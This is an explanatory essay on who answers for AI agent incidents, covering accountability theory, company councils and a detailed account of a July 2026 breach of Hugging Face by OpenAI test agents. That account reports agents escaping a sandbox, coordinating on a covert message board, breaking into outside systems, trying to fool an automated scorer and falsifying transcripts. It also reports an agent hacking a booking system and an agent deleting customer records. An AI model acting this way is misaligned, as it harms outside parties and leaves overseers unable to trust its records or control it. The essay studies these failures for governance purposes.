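# Governance councils that decide who is accountable after AI agent incidents

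## What it means to decide who answers for an AI agent's failure

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over several steps, such as running code or sending messages, with little human input. Companies use agents to write software, process documents and deal with customers. When an agent causes harm or oversteps its limits, someone has to establish what happened and say who must answer for it. A council, which is a group that is either standing or formed for one case, can do this work. Some councils consist of a company's own staff. Outside investigators, standing panels, regulators and courts can also do all or part of the work, and people disagree about which of them should.

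### Agents, incidents and near misses

Unlike a chatbot, an agent works in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes three steps in which the system plans how to make progress on a task, acts with the tools it has, and observes the outcome, then repeats. A language model does the planning, and the software around it turns its text into actions and feeds the results back in. That software can also contain approval checkpoints, where the agent stops until a person approves the next step. People choose whether and where to include checkpoints, and that choice matters a good deal after a failure.

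A user in Australia asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped another person, as Axios reported in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). This is an incident, meaning an event in which an agent caused harm or took significant actions outside its authorisation. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not. If a checkpoint had stopped the agent after it found a hole in the booking system but before it used it, the event would have been a near miss.

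Official US guidance uses a narrower term, "control incident", which *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) defines as significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. An agent that obeys a malicious command hidden in a web page may do great damage, but the agencies count its actions as instructed. The distinction matters for blame because a control incident may happen without anyone wanting the result, as the attacker does in a hijacking.

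### Accountability as a relationship

People use the word "accountability" loosely, often as praise. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens compared the concept to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a definition narrow enough to check against the facts. Under this definition, accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify what they did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

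A council is a forum in this sense if it meets every part of the definition. A company that publishes a frank account of its agent's failure has been transparent, but Bovens would not call this accountability if no particular body can question the account. A hearing would not qualify either if its outcome could change nothing for anyone. Being called to account differs from volunteering information because consequences are possible, even if the forum never imposes them.

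The definition still covers informal obligations and those the actor takes on voluntarily. The consequences can be as mild as bad publicity, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, typically cannot punish an agency but can expose its failings and leave parliament to apply pressure. So a company council that can only report to the board may still be a forum, as long as the board can act on those reports.

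### Four questions about one incident

Deciding who answers for an incident involves four questions that people often treat as one: what happened, what caused it, who is responsible, and who is legally liable. *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes Olsen (2015), who similarly divides accountability into establishing facts, assigning causality and responsibility, applying standards to conduct, and having the means to sanction it.

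The first two questions belong to investigation, the work of finding out what happened and why. Deciding who is responsible and what follows is adjudication, which requires a stated test and reasons. Responsibility here means that a person or organisation failed to do something it should and could have done. Liability is responsibility that the law enforces through damages, fines or punishment, and the law applies its own tests. Under strict liability, for instance, a party pays for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution.

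Suppose a furniture retailer asks an agent to find duplicate customer records. Overnight, the agent deletes 3,000 records, 400 of which belong to customers with open orders.

The transcript, which records the agent's actions and written reasoning during one run, shows what happened. The agent matched records by surname and postcode and then ran a delete command. The loss had three causes: the model treated two people in one household as one customer, the agent's account had permission to delete records, and nobody was on duty to notice. The orders would have survived if any one of these causes had been absent.

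An operations manager bears responsibility for giving the agent full access to save time, when the retailer's rules let agents flag duplicates but not delete them. The manager could and should have followed the rule. The model's developer contributed to the cause, but it had warned customers about exactly this kind of matching error, so a council might well not hold it responsible. The retailer is liable to the customers because their contracts are with the retailer. It owes them their furniture or their money, and the manager probably owes them nothing.

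These questions are separate, so the developer shouldn't necessarily have to pay just because the model made the mistake. Likewise, the retailer's refunds aren't necessarily an admission that it had been careless.

### The chain of people who could answer

The retailer's case had few characters. In practice the chain is longer:

- The developer trained the model, tested it and decided to release it.
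- Tool suppliers provide the software that the agent operates, such as a database or a booking system, including any security holes in it.
- The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work.
- Inside the deployer, one person set the agent's permissions: which accounts it can use, and what it can do with them.
- Another person was meant to watch. This is usually the human nearest to the event, and so an easy one to blame.
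- The user set the task.

One company can occupy several of these places at once, and a cloud provider that hosts the model may add another.

*LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications of language models, matches each group with the records it can use to account for its part. The application's developers, for example, should be able to produce logs and explain their design choices. The framework also notes that no single party has a complete view of how the system behaves. A council that hears only from the deployer will therefore get an incomplete account, even if the deployer is honest.

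Writers disagree about who should be responsible when an AI agent fails. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) assigns final responsibility to the user for having used the service at all. It argues that the model only makes recommendations, which the agent software turns into acts, however inappropriate they are. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), which draws on the views of corporate practitioners, describes regulators who expect the deployer, not the model vendor, to answer for failures, and practitioners who reply that a deployer can hardly oversee every agent and decision. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that the leading AI laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, with a share for companies whose hosting or deployment choices contributed.

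The UK's Automated Vehicles Act offers a precedent for moving responsibility as control moves. The Act shifts liability from a car's occupant to the manufacturer or software developer once the vehicle reaches a certain level of autonomy, as the European think tank interface points out in a policy brief on AI agents. This is harder to apply to agents because several parties can each have some control, as in the fitness class example. The user chose the goal but may not have known the method, the developer could have trained the model not to break into things, and the supplier of the booking system could have secured it.

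Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, and describes four ways for a forum to deal with it: hold to account the whole organisation, the person at the top, every member equally, or each individual in proportion to their contribution. Holding the organisation to account is easiest for outsiders, because they don't have to work out who did what inside it. Bovens considers the individual approach morally much better for sanctions, but it requires the most evidence.

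With agents, even the organisation can be hard to identify. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes how people can observe an agent's harmful behaviour without being able to trace it to the operator who controls the agent. It proposes planting a marker that lets the model's vendor trace the agent to a session and an account. When agents trigger one another's actions, responsibility spreads over several owners, users and designers. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) raises this problem and leaves open whether the owner, the triggering user or the deploying organisation should answer.

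### The responsibility gap

The agent itself cannot be the accountable party. Accountability, as Bovens defines it, is a relationship that needs an actor who can justify its conduct and face consequences. A developer can retrain an agent or switch it off, but that is closer to repair than to punishment. The humans are hard to judge because none of them chose the particular act. In 2024, New York City's MyCity chatbot told business owners that they could legally take a cut of their workers' tips. Farrar (2026) points out in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* that nobody at City Hall had written that answer.

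Agents add steps between human choices and their results. *Acting with AI* (2026) observes that the causal chain is short when someone asks a chatbot to draft an email, because that person still decides whether to send it. An agent can send the email without that decision. It can also pass parts of its task to other agents, until no human can easily reconstruct how the result came about.

Andreas Matthias raised a philosophical version of this worry in *The responsibility gap* (2004), before today's agents existed. He starts from the principle that people can fairly be held responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. With ordinary machines, the operating manual settles who has control, because the operator can learn from it what the machine will do. You are responsible if you burn your house down with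 a candle that was working normally, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

A machine that learns upsets this arrangement. Its behaviour depends partly on what it meets after it leaves the factory, so the manufacturer cannot predict it, and no manual can tell the operator what to expect. Matthias imagines a robot pet that discovers that galloping saves its battery, and then runs into a small child. Neither the manufacturer nor the parents had enough control over the galloping for it to be fair to blame them. That leaves harm for which no one is justly responsible, and this is the gap. (An agent need not keep learning in Matthias's sense to raise the difficulty, since each step of its loop depends on what the previous step turned up.)

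Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, argues that the idea of a responsibility gap rests on false assumptions about how technology develops and what responsibility is. Johnson also collects objections to the control principle, which is the idea that people are responsible only for what they can control. Strict liability already makes people answer for outcomes they could not control, and some philosophers hold that answering for risky products is part of being an engineer.

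Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, trace agents' failures to human decisions. If an agent deletes a company's live systems, humans defined the permissions that allowed it, designed the training and authorised the deployment. They argue that attributing the event to the agent's "autonomy" hides those decisions. California law now takes the same position. AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to Srinivasan (2026), writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal. The law removes that defence but doesn't settle which party should pay. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, still finds essential gaps in liability, especially for model developers.

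The reply seems right about most cases. It judges people for the earlier choices that made the act possible, which they did control. Matthias partly allows for this in a footnote, which says that the maker of a self-adjusting elevator might still answer for selling it without proper warnings. The type of act is also often predictable even when the specific act is not. NIST, NSA and CISA tell operators to design security on the expectation that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses. Given that advice, and after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, an operator who leaves a weakness unfixed can hardly claim that nobody could have foreseen an agent exploiting it.

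But some of the gap remains. Medsker and Virmani themselves stress that no single actor controls every link in the chain. If everyone made reasonable choices and the harm came from how those choices combined, a council should find nobody responsible, even if that is unsatisfying for the person who was harmed.

The law could still make someone pay. A group at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whose work Farrar describes, would treat agents much as medieval English law treated dogs, with owners answering for their animals and closer regulation of dangerous ones. The hard cases are the "wolves", dangerous systems with no identifiable owner. But the law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if the courts see AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to show negligence in testing, release, monitoring or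 safeguards, so liability would again depend on who failed to do what.

### Which bodies can take on which question

No single body has to address all four questions. An investigator may deliberately stop after identifying causes. A company council can go on to decide who is responsible, but it cannot settle what is legally owed to people outside the company. A court can settle that, but it examines facts and causes only as far as the case requires.

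| Question | Bodies that can take it on | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Staff of the deployer or developer; outside investigators | A timeline based on transcripts and other records |
| What caused it? | Company councils; outside investigators | An account of technical and human causes |
| Who is responsible? | Company councils; standing outside panels; regulators | A finding, by a stated test and with reasons |
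| Who is legally liable? | Courts; regulators with the power to fine | Damages, fines or punishment |

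## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 and the outside inquiry into it

The best documented review of an agent failure so far concerns the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents broke into the platform during a test. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published the results of an inquiry it had carried out with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI was both developer and deployer, so the usual dispute between the two doesn't arise, and accountability depends on what people inside the company knew and decided.

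### From a test to a break-in

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit security flaws, using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve hidden data. Most of the agents in the breach ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and about 5% ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full ability. It relied on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

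The agents got round both restrictions by using an internal software service as an improvised message board and as a route to the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. By 19 July they had also broken into part of OpenAI's infrastructure, where they read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

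No human directed any of this, so it was a control incident as the US agencies use the term. The tasks partly explain the incident. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those may have no solution. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among these 198. Agents that had run out of permitted approaches rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to find the message board and join in.

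### Warnings that reached different people

The breach followed two months of warning signs. Most of these dates come from OpenAI's technical report and its summary post of the same day, and METR's report adds when Hugging Face shut the agents out:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people saw and did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Began leaving one another messages during training, and reached the internet | An OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access |
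| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of the shared software service | A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the test and the message board, and advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Responders found the administrator-level break-in, rebuilt the service and blocked the route they had found |
| 7–8 July | Set up a new message board and got back onto the internet | OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July |
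| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion. OpenAI got in touch as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| 19–21 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to its agents. It told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July |

OpenAI's enquiry of 17 July shows that it did not suspect itself. According to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, Hugging Face already thought that an AI agent acting on its own was behind the intrusion, but did not know whose agent it was. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face had gone to the FBI before OpenAI made the connection.

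OpenAI says the leaders of the 5 July response did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. They thought they were dealing with a compromised service, so they rebuilt it. The rebuild happened to wipe the message board, but the agents replaced it within days.

Ranjit Singh (2026) argues in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* that nobody connected the warnings because each group saw the agents' activity as a different kind of problem. A researcher reading a transcript could see odd model behaviour, a security system could register suspicious use of credentials, and an infrastructure operator could see a service misbehaving. Each view suggested a different remedy, but none suggested reconsidering the test as a whole.

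Singh compares the restart to the Challenger space shuttle disaster. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that people at NASA had repeatedly judged technical problems manageable, and came to treat earlier decisions to proceed as grounds for accepting more problems. Singh wants a safety team to weigh the findings of research and security staff before any restart, with the authority to withhold approval. The company would have to record its evidence and reasons so others could examine the decision later.

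This account fits late May and early July well, but it fits 27 June less well. The responders that day had already connected the network activity, the test and the message board, so they understood most of what was happening, yet they advised against stopping the run. OpenAI's technical report doesn't give the reasons for that judgement about risk. A council deciding who was responsible would probably start with that judgement. It would need to know what the on-call staff understood about the agents' abilities, whether they had the authority to stop the run, and whether anyone had told them about the sightings in May.

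OpenAI comes close to conceding that it should have acted sooner. It wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in its summary post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it used the word "should". A finding of responsibility requires both that OpenAI could have acted sooner and that it should have. But OpenAI qualifies both statements with "the benefit of hindsight", and neither identifies a person or team that fell short of what was reasonable at the time.

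### How the outsiders got in

Within days, OpenAI came under pressure to explain itself. It promised a technical report after a review with external advisers, overseen by its Safety and Security Committee, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, met OpenAI executives and asked them to release the details of the attack and provide $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence.

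On 29 July OpenAI agreed terms with METR, which had just published a general proposal for investigations of this kind. The team was Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra from METR and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, which it values at roughly $400,000 in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

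The agreement listed seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. The seventh, which OpenAI asked for, was whether the test's design had contributed. OpenAI also set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the evidence the team saw came from 7 July or later.

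Under these terms, the team would not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes. It also would not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The agents' later break-in at OpenAI fell after the end date.

### Six days on site

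OpenAI and METR had planned a single two-day visit. The team arrived on the evening of 29 July and received about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. It asked for more and got about 200 further transcripts along with the full contents of the message board, which arrived late on the last day. The team warned in its draft report that it could not draw confident conclusions.

OpenAI invited the team back for 5 and 6 August. By then the team could check how complete its set of transcripts was by tracing messages on the board to the agents that wrote them. It sampled 15 messages about Hugging Face and could match only three to a transcript in the set. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then assembled a much fuller set using a simple search that the team could inspect, and the team returned on 15 and 16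 August to study it.

METR worked from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, which it estimates captured slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. It also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR could not run experiments on the research model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had cut off access to that model, even for its own researchers.

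The three-person team had too much material to read themselves. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so the team gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the breach. These analysis agents made mistakes that the team did not catch for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent under study had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, and the analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent suggested that the first had been too harsh, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the act. METR found no sign that the model lied to the team, but says it might have missed such lies.

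### Who controlled the text

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except a general description of the scope and terms. METR kept the right to state whether OpenAI had removed anything important, and it reports that nothing important is missing beyond what the text points out. The private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' written reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed 30 direct quotations in the public one, so METR paraphrased some of the others.

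OpenAI also commented on successive drafts, and the team corrected errors and changed the structure, emphasis and tone. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, but OpenAI drew on METR's work to write it.

METR says in a footnote that its team knew the report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this concern influenced judgement calls during drafting, editing and the negotiation of redactions. METR says it stands by its substantive claims, but readers can't tell which passages the concern softened, or by how much.

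### What the team found

About 1,200 agents used the message board during the period, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part. Some agents specialised in coordinating the others and handing out work.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to produce the right answer to any task. Their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject answers they had not reached in the intended way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the answer it already had.

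Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to join. METR's search found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them did.

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained entries that the agents had falsified to show a different action or result from what had happened. This is the most troubling finding for anyone who has to judge an incident from its records. All the cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, and the agents' reasoning was about deceiving the scorer, not people, but METR could not rule out subtler falsification. The team did not discover that the tampering had worked until its last visit, so an inquiry that ended after the planned two days would have published without this finding.

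### Two reports on the same day

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, compares the two reports. OpenAI's is 37 pages and METR's is 91, but OpenAI's covers a much longer period, from the first signs to the clean-up. Forlini notes that OpenAI left out the prompt it had given the agents, and that its report was less technical than the one Hugging Face had already published.

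The two accounts of tampering are hard to reconcile. OpenAI acknowledges that agents tried to alter their records, but says no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR found altered entries in the transcripts OpenAI had supplied. The two reports may describe different logs, or OpenAI may have missed what METR caught. Neither report settles which explanation is right, and METR had no chance to raise the discrepancy before publication.

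The accounts also differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI's technical report describes agents trying to find or steal solutions, whereas METR and Redwood told Fortune that the agents already had their answers and wanted to trick the scorer. The motive affects the remedy, because keeping solutions off the internet would help against an agent that is looking for answers but would do little about one that wants to corrupt the evidence of how it got them. OpenAI's summary post is closer to METR and Redwood's account, since it describes agents that kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the correct answers.

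Both reports address what happened, one of the four questions that an incident raises. METR's report covers the week of the attack in more detail, while OpenAI's also covers the months before and the days after.

METR could examine only some of the causes, because its terms did not let it check OpenAI's account of training and monitoring. It pointed to the impossible tasks, which the test's creators put at 30–40% of the total, and to OpenAI's decision to launch tens of thousands of agents at once, some with budgets large enough to run for days. OpenAI traced the causes back to training, when some agents had received rewards after probing their surroundings in unintended ways, and the habit grew. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring agents' written reasoning but was not running it on these tests. The company says its current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before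 the breach.

Nobody asked either group to rule on responsibility, and neither did. OpenAI admits to weaknesses in how it handled early warnings and promises clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve a restart. Staff who receive a severe alert will have to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. If the earlier rules were unclear, the on-call staff of 27 June are less to blame, and the managers who should have written better rules are more to blame. But this is an inference from the promised changes, and a council would have to hear from the people concerned before making it a finding.

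Liability for the breach remained undecided. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI the week the two reports came out, and other states' attorneys general had asked the company to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### The dispute over independence

Critics objected that the team was far too small and the scope far too narrow, since it left out the break-in at OpenAI itself and the question of whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. Some refused to call the inquiry independent, because the company under examination had chosen the dates, agreed the questions, supplied the evidence and edited the result, and METR would need its goodwill to get access again. Singh is milder but wants similar changes: time to verify the evidence, a remit that includes the company's decisions, and access that continues even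 if the conclusions are unwelcome.

METR responds to some of this in its report. OpenAI invited the team back twice when the evidence proved incomplete, handed over more than a thousand transcripts that it attested were unredacted, and raised the limits on how fast the team could process them. METR argues that bringing in outsiders early, while a company is still working out what happened, is valuable and sets a strong precedent. It also says it wants to counteract companies' incentives to keep such incidents private. Companies might have refused any further inquiries after a harsher one.

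This is a good defence of METR's answers, but a weaker one of the inquiry's scope. The team published its terms and its doubts, pressed for better data and got it, and reported falsified transcripts that are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own account. Although the advice of 27 June and the restart of 7 July both fall within the dates that OpenAI set, none of the seven questions covered whether those decisions were sound. METR mentions the pause and the restart in its report, relying on what OpenAI told the team. The public has only OpenAI's explanation of why people let the tests go on.

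## The case for letting the company's own council decide

The case for an internal council starts from the company's authority over its own staff and records. OpenAI does not need permission to ask its on-call staff why they let the test continue on 27 June. It employs them, holds their messages and can change the rules they were following. An outside team has to negotiate for access to the same people and records.

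### What insiders can do that outsiders can't

Someone has to stop the agent before anyone can judge the people behind it, and the deployer is usually best placed to stop it because it controls the agent's accounts and tools. A council that meets the same day can also secure the records while they are complete. METR arrived more than two weeks after the attack and at first had only a fraction of the transcripts.

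Interpreting a transcript also takes local knowledge. The furniture retailer's transcript would show the agent's delete command, but not that the manager had broken a company rule by allowing it. Someone who works at the company knows its rules or knows whom to ask.

The number of incidents also favours an internal council. IBM Institute for Business Value's *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (2026) surveyed 2,000 technology leaders, whose organisations had an average of 54 agent incidents in the past year. The leaders rated 17% of these as high severity, meaning that they took more than four hours to contain. That is about one incident a week and nine serious ones a year. The leading laboratories have far more. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. No outside body could examine more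 than a tiny fraction of these as closely as METR examined one.

This argument is strong, but it depends on calling incidents small because they were contained quickly, which is how IBM measures severity. A customer whose medical records leaked for ten minutes would not consider the incident small. The same leaders reported that 37% of incidents led mainly to data exposure or a security breach, so many of the quickly contained ones must have done so too.

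A council can't hear tens of thousands of cases either. Someone below it has to sort them, and a case that looks minor at that stage may never reach the council. OpenAI's responders made this kind of judgement on 27 June. The argument for insiders therefore depends on how well they sort incidents as well as how well they judge the serious ones.

### Who sits on the council

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) gives official guidance on how to organise this in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework divides up the work in a way that suggests who should sit on a standing council, though it doesn't prescribe one.

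Senior leaders decide what the company may use agents for, which data the agents may reach and how staff escalate problems. Product teams design, test and monitor the agents. Cybersecurity teams set basic protections and respond to incidents, and users report faults promptly. A typical council has members from engineering, security and risk, and a lawyer who knows what the company's contracts require of suppliers. Some councils add an outside member, who can more easily ask questions that would embarrass a colleague.

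The business owner, who wanted the agent's work done, usually has a seat as well. This is awkward because the same person often chose the agent's permissions. At the furniture retailer, that person is the operations manager, who should give evidence about the deleted records but not vote on who was responsible.

One of IMDA's case studies shows how a company can assign these roles before an incident. The professional services firm PwC Singapore uses three agents to draft sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" is accountable for ensuring that the system is used appropriately and with enough human oversight. A technology risk team advises on controls, the in-house AI group builds and monitors the system, and subject specialists check each draft before anyone relies on it. If a false claim got past these checks, a council would know whom to call and what each of them had agreed to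 do.

But the council shouldn't find the owner responsible just because of the title. If the AI group had changed the model without telling the owner, the owner would still have to answer the council's questions, but the council might well find the AI group responsible.

### What the charter fixes in advance

A council's charter sets out its powers and rules. The charter's most basic job is to ensure that every agent has a named owner. With ordinary software, the team that built a feature owns its faults, but Iyer (2026) points out in *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* that a harmful act by an agent may implicate the model, the person who wrote its instructions, the team that maintains its tools and the manager who approved it. Ownership is especially unclear where one team's agent passes its output to another team's system, which may treat an estimate as a fact.

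Iyer recommends deciding in advance who owns each of these areas, what triggers an escalation and who has the authority to contain the agent. A team can have some of these in place and still lack the others. The owner may never be alerted, because most alerts detect errors and an agent can do harm without causing an error. Or the alerts may work well but nobody has the authority to act on them. Iyer reached these conclusions by scoring model teams against a set of scenarios. The exercise shows what goes wrong when nobody owns an area, but not how many real companies are in that position.

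IMDA wants companies to give every agent its own verifiable identity, tie it to a human user, a department or a supervising agent, and record it in a central register. A charter should be stricter and always name a person, because a supervising agent cannot be accountable and a department brings back the problem of many hands.

The charter also sets severity levels. Under IMDA's guidance, low-priority alerts can wait for a scheduled review, while a high-priority alert might halt the agent until a human has assessed it. A catastrophic malfunction may call for shutting the agent down and switching to a fallback. The charter has to specify who assesses high-priority alerts and whether the same person may restart the agent. OpenAI promised clearer restart rules only after its breach.

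A council could sort incidents with a scale like the one used by Dayos, an automation company in Singapore. According to IMDA, Dayos decided how much freedom to give its AI agent by rating every type of internal IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a human could realistically check each step. The agent handles the safest 60% of requests without an engineer, needs an engineer's approval for another 30%, and may not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The questions about harm and reversibility would work equally well for incidents.

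Dayos also has a reviewer who checks a sample of the agent's unsupervised work every two weeks. A council could do the same with incidents that staff classed as minor. This would not catch every misclassified incident, but staff would know that someone might check their decisions.

Finally, the charter should follow IMDA's advice to companies and make sure that nobody can delete the records of an agent's failures. A council whose members work alongside the people under review needs this rule even more than an outside investigator does.

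### How a case moves through the council

Suppose the furniture retailer has such a council. One morning, a clerk reports that orders are missing. The security lead suspends the agent's account and copies the transcript and the agent's permission history. Under the charter, the case is serious because 400 customers are waiting for furniture and the company may not be able to restore every record, so the council meets that day. If the agent had only mislabelled a few duplicates, its owner would have corrected them and written a short entry in the incident log.

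An engineer who had no part in the deployment puts together the timeline. The council then questions the operations manager, the staff who run the permissions system, and the person who was supposed to supervise the agent. It also asks the model's developer about the matching error. IMDA advises deployers to settle such obligations in their contracts and to ask suppliers for records of what their agents did. Without those terms, the developer can decline to answer.

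The council finds that the manager broke the rule against letting agents delete records. It may also fault the company's leaders for letting one manager lift a company-wide restriction without a second approval. It then removes the agent's ability to delete records, requires a second approval to lift company-wide restrictions, and decides who must test the agent before it restarts. The findings go to the board, which can discipline the manager or overrule the council.

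An outside body could reach the same findings, but it would have to persuade the retailer to act on them, whereas the council can change the permissions the same afternoon. The drawback is that the council's members may have to criticise the leaders who appointed them, and in this case it is much easier to hold only the manager accountable.

### The White House Accord

The US government has largely accepted the argument for leaving this work to companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, though the White House's later statement lists SpaceX in place of xAI. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI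 had all recently disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during testing.

The accord calls for four layers of control but set no dates. The companies agreed dates with the administration on 3 December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| Layer | What it is for | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment, and keep them from breaking into systems | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
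| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing the work |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and make sure that the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

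The best feature of this design is that the committee hears directly from the people who do the checking, which would make it harder for executives to keep bad news from the board. Such concealment is dangerous because an insider's knowledge is of little use if nobody with power acts on it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, recounts a New York Times report from the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

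The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Even the deadline for the board committee is not firm, as the companies "will aim" to have it meet by the end of January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. The text allows for later laws.

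The accord contains less than Sacks's phrase suggests. Its layers concern whether controls work and whether companies repair them, but none requires anyone to decide who was responsible for a particular incident or to publish an answer. A board committee could do this, since it can question executives and impose consequences, but a company could meet every deadline without the committee doing so.

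### What executives say about their own companies

Many large companies already have some of this structure on paper. IBM commissioned a survey in September 2026 of 3,221 executives at employers with at least 1,000 staff in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. *AI agents are testing corporate governance* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 98% said their organisation had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level, and 26% had a board committee devoted to AI. Eighty per cent said an AI-related incident had reached their board or senior executives in the past year.

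Only 40% of the organisations where an incident reached top leadership cited a change to their AI governance policy or framework in response. When asked which post was answerable for harm done by an agent, survey respondents most often chose the chief information officer or chief technology officer, but only 17% did so.

Nordqvist (2026), in *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*, cautions against concluding that companies hear about incidents and then do nothing. A company that left its policy alone may have retrained staff or changed its software, and a sound policy may not need changing after every failure. The survey also counted data exposure, security breaches and bad AI-driven decisions as incidents, so the 80% isn't a figure for agents alone.

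The 17% figure shows that companies don't agree on which post should answer, but not that each company is confused. One bank might name its head of risk and another its chief operating officer, and both could have a clear arrangement. A better test for confusion within a company would be to ask several people there, separately, who answers for a particular agent, and see whether they give the same name.

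A survey of this kind cannot show whether the named person ever had to answer for anything. The respondents described their own organisations and could report only the incidents they knew about. IBM also sells AI technology and consulting, which gives it a commercial interest in the subject. To learn whether company councils judge well, a researcher would need case files that show what the councils found, whom they held responsible and what changed afterwards.

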